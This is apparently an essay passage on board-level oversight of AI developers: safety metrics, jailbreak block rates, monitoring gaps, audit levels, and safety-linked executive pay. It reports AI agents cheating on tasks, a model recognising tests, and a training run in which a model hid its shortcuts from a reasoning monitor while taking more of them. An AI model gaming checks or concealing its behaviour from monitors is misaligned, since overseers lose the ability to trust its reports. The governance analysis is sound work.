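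Boards could track a model's test results against danger thresholds, but these results are often inconclusive. Google's tests of its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds. These covered help with cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight. "Cannot rule out" may mean that the model came close or that the tests were too weak to tell, and directors would need to know which. Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier Google models, and it is unclear how much this affected the results. Mowshowitz often could not tell what the scores in Google's 217-page safety report meant, and a part-time director probably couldn't either.

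Incident counts are easier to interpret with an outside comparison. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, measures how often AI agents cheat on a task instead of doing it. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and more than 10% for several other developers' models. An agent with 1,000 chances to cheat in a day would cheat about 8 times at the first rate and 41 times at the second. Directors also need to know how serious the cases are, because a skipped step in a spreadsheet and an attack on another company each add one to the count.

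The share of activity under monitoring is easier for non-specialists to understand. But a figure of 95% can still mislead a board if the other 5% consists of hacking tests like those OpenAI ran without its monitors in July 2026. A list of what the company does not monitor would be more useful than the percentage.

Average response times can also hide a very slow response. In September 2026, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop an agent after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If a company handled one alert that slowly and 99 others in five minutes each, its average would be about six and a half minutes, well within a 30-minute limit. Directors should therefore see the slowest response time as well as the average.

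Overdue work can reveal a problem before anything breaks. Kroll and colleagues point out that risk estimates tend to assume proper maintenance, which organisations undervalue. Campos and colleagues recommend a risk register, a list that gives each risk an owner and an action plan with dates. A board could ask how many of those deadlines were missed, including any that were extended.

Computing power is the easiest of the six to count, and OpenAI's directors could have used it to check whether the Superalignment team got the 20% it was promised.

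### Two thresholds and the action they trigger

Directors who see a worrying number still have to decide what to do about it. Campos and colleagues recommend pairing risk indicators with control indicators, which helps directors decide because once a model crosses the danger threshold, its safeguards must meet a minimum standard.

Campos and colleagues use a model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, as an example of a risk indicator. If the model scores 60%, the company must protect it to security level 3, on a scale of how hard a model is to steal. This control is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. A company that cannot reach level 3 must pause development until it can. The figures are fictional, and the researchers acknowledge that linking test scores to real damage remains difficult.

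A paying customer can misuse a model even if it is well protected against theft, so the board needs another control indicator, such as how often jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) succeed. The 91% in the invented company's board papers is the share of attacks blocked, which means that 9 in 100 get through, compared with 2 in 100 at the 98% target. Someone who tries ten different attacks, each with an independent chance of working, would succeed at least once about 61% of the time if the safeguards block 91% of attacks, and 18% of the time if they block 98%. Directors might react quite differently to 61% and 18% than to 91% and 98%, although both pairs describe the same safeguards.

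Campos and colleagues advise companies to set the thresholds before the final training run, partly to avoid the pressure of a release date. Developers can roughly predict a larger model's capabilities from the results of smaller ones, so they can start building safeguards early. If the board approved the 98% target in the autumn as a condition of launching, it would not have to choose one in February with $300 million at stake.

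Somebody also has to choose the risk tolerance, which is the 1% a year in the Cybench example. Campos and colleagues think a regulator should do this, as in aviation. The US standard there allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. None of the twelve AI companies in SaferAI's audit had stated an equivalent figure. A board that declines to set one still accepts some risk whenever it lets a launch go ahead, without knowing how much.

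### What a delay is worth

Suppose a larger invented developer can delay a launch at a cost of $2 billion, and its safety team expects the extra work to cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1.5%. The delay is worth its cost if an accident would cost more than about $133 billion, because 1.5% of that is $2 billion. If the extra work cuts the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the accident would have to cost more than $2 trillion.

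Accident records cannot show which estimate is right. To detect a fall from 3% to 1.5% reliably, researchers would need about 1,500 launches with the extra work and 1,500 without it, far more than the leading developers will make in the foreseeable future. The estimate therefore has to come from expert judgement. Kroll and colleagues describe the common mistake of multiplying several probabilities of failure, each assumed to be low, and then ignoring the tiny result. Five safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 100,000 attempts if their failures were independent, but could do so as often as once in ten if a single trick defeats them all.

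Revenue forecasts are uncertain too, but the finance chief learns every quarter how wrong the last one was. A safety team that estimates a 3% chance of an accident and then sees none learns almost nothing about whether the estimate was right.

The answer also depends on whose losses the directors count. Suppose an accident would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $400 billion.

| Cut in the chance of an accident | Expected saving for the company | Expected saving for everyone |
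|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percentage points | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

Only the $7.5 billion is more than the $2 billion cost of the delay. Directors who counted only the company's losses would launch on time even if they fully believed the safety team. A public benefit corporation's public purpose gives its directors a legal reason to count losses outside the company too.

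If they count outsiders' losses from an accident, they should also count what customers lose by waiting for a useful product. If that is another $1 billion, the delay costs $3 billion in total and is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $500 billion accident by at least 0.6 percentage points.

This gives the directors an easier question than the exact probability. They may disagree about whether the extra work cuts the risk by one point or two, but both answers favour the delay. If half of them think the work cuts it by only 0.1 points, they at least know what they disagree about and can ask the safety team for evidence on it before they vote.

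### A number that improved while the problem grew

BP's directors saw an accurate injury rate, but it did not measure the risk of explosions. An AI developer can have a worse problem, because training a model to score well on a metric can change what the metric measures.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a check without doing the task. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so it discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts as well as from taking them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

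- Terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A board that tracked only how often the model discussed shortcuts would have seen a 61% improvement. But if the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones had risen from about 11 to about 46.

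In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. One small run is enough to show that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but not how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

Google found the problem because it measured the solutions separately from the reasoning. A board could likewise ask for two independent measures of each major danger, and ask management to keep one of them out of both model training and staff targets. Google says it avoids training its models directly against its monitors for a similar reason.

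People can also game a metric. A team that gets a bonus for fewer incidents can earn it by preventing incidents or by not recording them. Managers can also pick a flattering comparison without changing any number. Mowshowitz complains that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. Directors can prevent this by choosing the comparison before they see the results.

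### Who checks the numbers

Since managers choose most of what directors read, somebody outside management needs to check it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, much as financial auditors verify accounts. The auditors would interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions and allocates computing power. They could define their own metrics instead of just confirming the company's, and they would protect their criteria against gaming. The board would get the full report, even if the public got a shortened one.

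The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is current best practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, even a board with a good audit report can't be sure that management hasn't misled the auditors.

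AI companies change faster than most audits can follow, so a conclusion may be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to be listed with its assumptions and to lapse when they stop being true. For example, a finding that a company monitors all its training runs might lapse when the company starts a new kind of run. Directors who receive a report every six months would then at least know which parts no longer apply.

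Some of the six metrics can be audited much like financial accounts. An auditor can check the computing power a team received, the tests that ran without monitors, the time of each alert and the number of missed deadlines, because all of these leave records. No comparable record can confirm a claim that the risk of catastrophe is low. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of its own misalignment risk but doubted the method behind it, and a board may have to accept that kind of answer for some time.

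Auditors also need protection from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and looking for other ways to fund audits. A board could help by having one of its own committees hire the auditor, as audit committees do with financial auditors. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies, so they have some interest in its success. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise and propose a separate body to hold the auditors accountable.

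### Paying executives for safety

Once directors have a metric they trust, they can make executives' pay depend on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests that pay should depend only weakly on a noisy metric. Such schemes may not last. After one year, Boeing's directors cut the share of the bonus tied to safety.

Research on boards gives only indirect evidence about these bonuses. Jiang and colleagues found lower mortality at hospitals that judged executives partly on quality, and Guo and Wang found fewer injuries at companies that became more likely to put safety targets in the chief executive's pay. But neither study isolates the effect of pay. Good management could explain the lower mortality, and higher safety spending could explain the fewer injuries.

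### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft tied pay to cybersecurity in 2024, after Chinese and Russian hackers had broken into its systems and a federal review board had urged the company to change its security culture. *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), written testimony to Congress by the company's president, describes the bonus as one of several changes. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, took personal responsibility for security instead of delegating it. Senior executives set aside part of their weekly meeting for it, and Microsoft assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. Nadella told staff to put security ahead of any conflicting priority, even if that meant postponing new features. The board of directors discussed the security culture and had the final say on the pay plan.

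These changes are very close to making a technical issue a strategic priority. They are good evidence for the link to decisions, although the pressure came from two successful attacks and a critical government report rather than from a metric in the board papers.

Microsoft tied only a small part of its chief executive's pay to security. According to HR Brew (2024), cybersecurity would count for a third of each senior leader's individual evaluation from July 2024. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) shows that these evaluations decided 30% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus and 50% of other top executives'. Security was therefore worth about 10% of Nadella's bonus and 17% of theirs, while revenue and profit decided 70% of his. Shares made up 83% of his target pay, so the cash bonus was at most 17% of it and the security part at most 1.7%.

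Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus to reflect his accountability for security, and received $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million, Fortune (2024) reports. His total pay for the year was still more than $79 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so he gave up between 6% and 7% of what he would otherwise have earned. His request exposed a weakness in the existing formula, which would have paid him the full $10.66 million despite the security failures.

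Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says that the security programme made "significant progress" that year, but this is the company's own assessment. The bonus did not start the programme, which began in November 2023, six months before Microsoft announced the pay change. Even a clear fall in successful attacks would not show that the bonus helped, because Microsoft changed staffing, responsibilities and pay at about the same time. The engineers seem more likely to have caused any improvement than 1.7% of one person's pay.

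An executive can also earn more by neglecting safety if the safety part of a bonus is small. Suppose an executive has a target bonus of $10 million, of which $7 million depends on financial results and $1 million on safety. If neglecting safety raises the financial part by 15%, the executive gains $1.05 million and loses at most $1 million. The directors could reverse this incentive by halving the whole bonus after a serious safety failure. But an executive with $5 million to lose has a strong reason to classify a failure as minor, so someone whose pay does not depend on the classification would have to decide what counts as serious.
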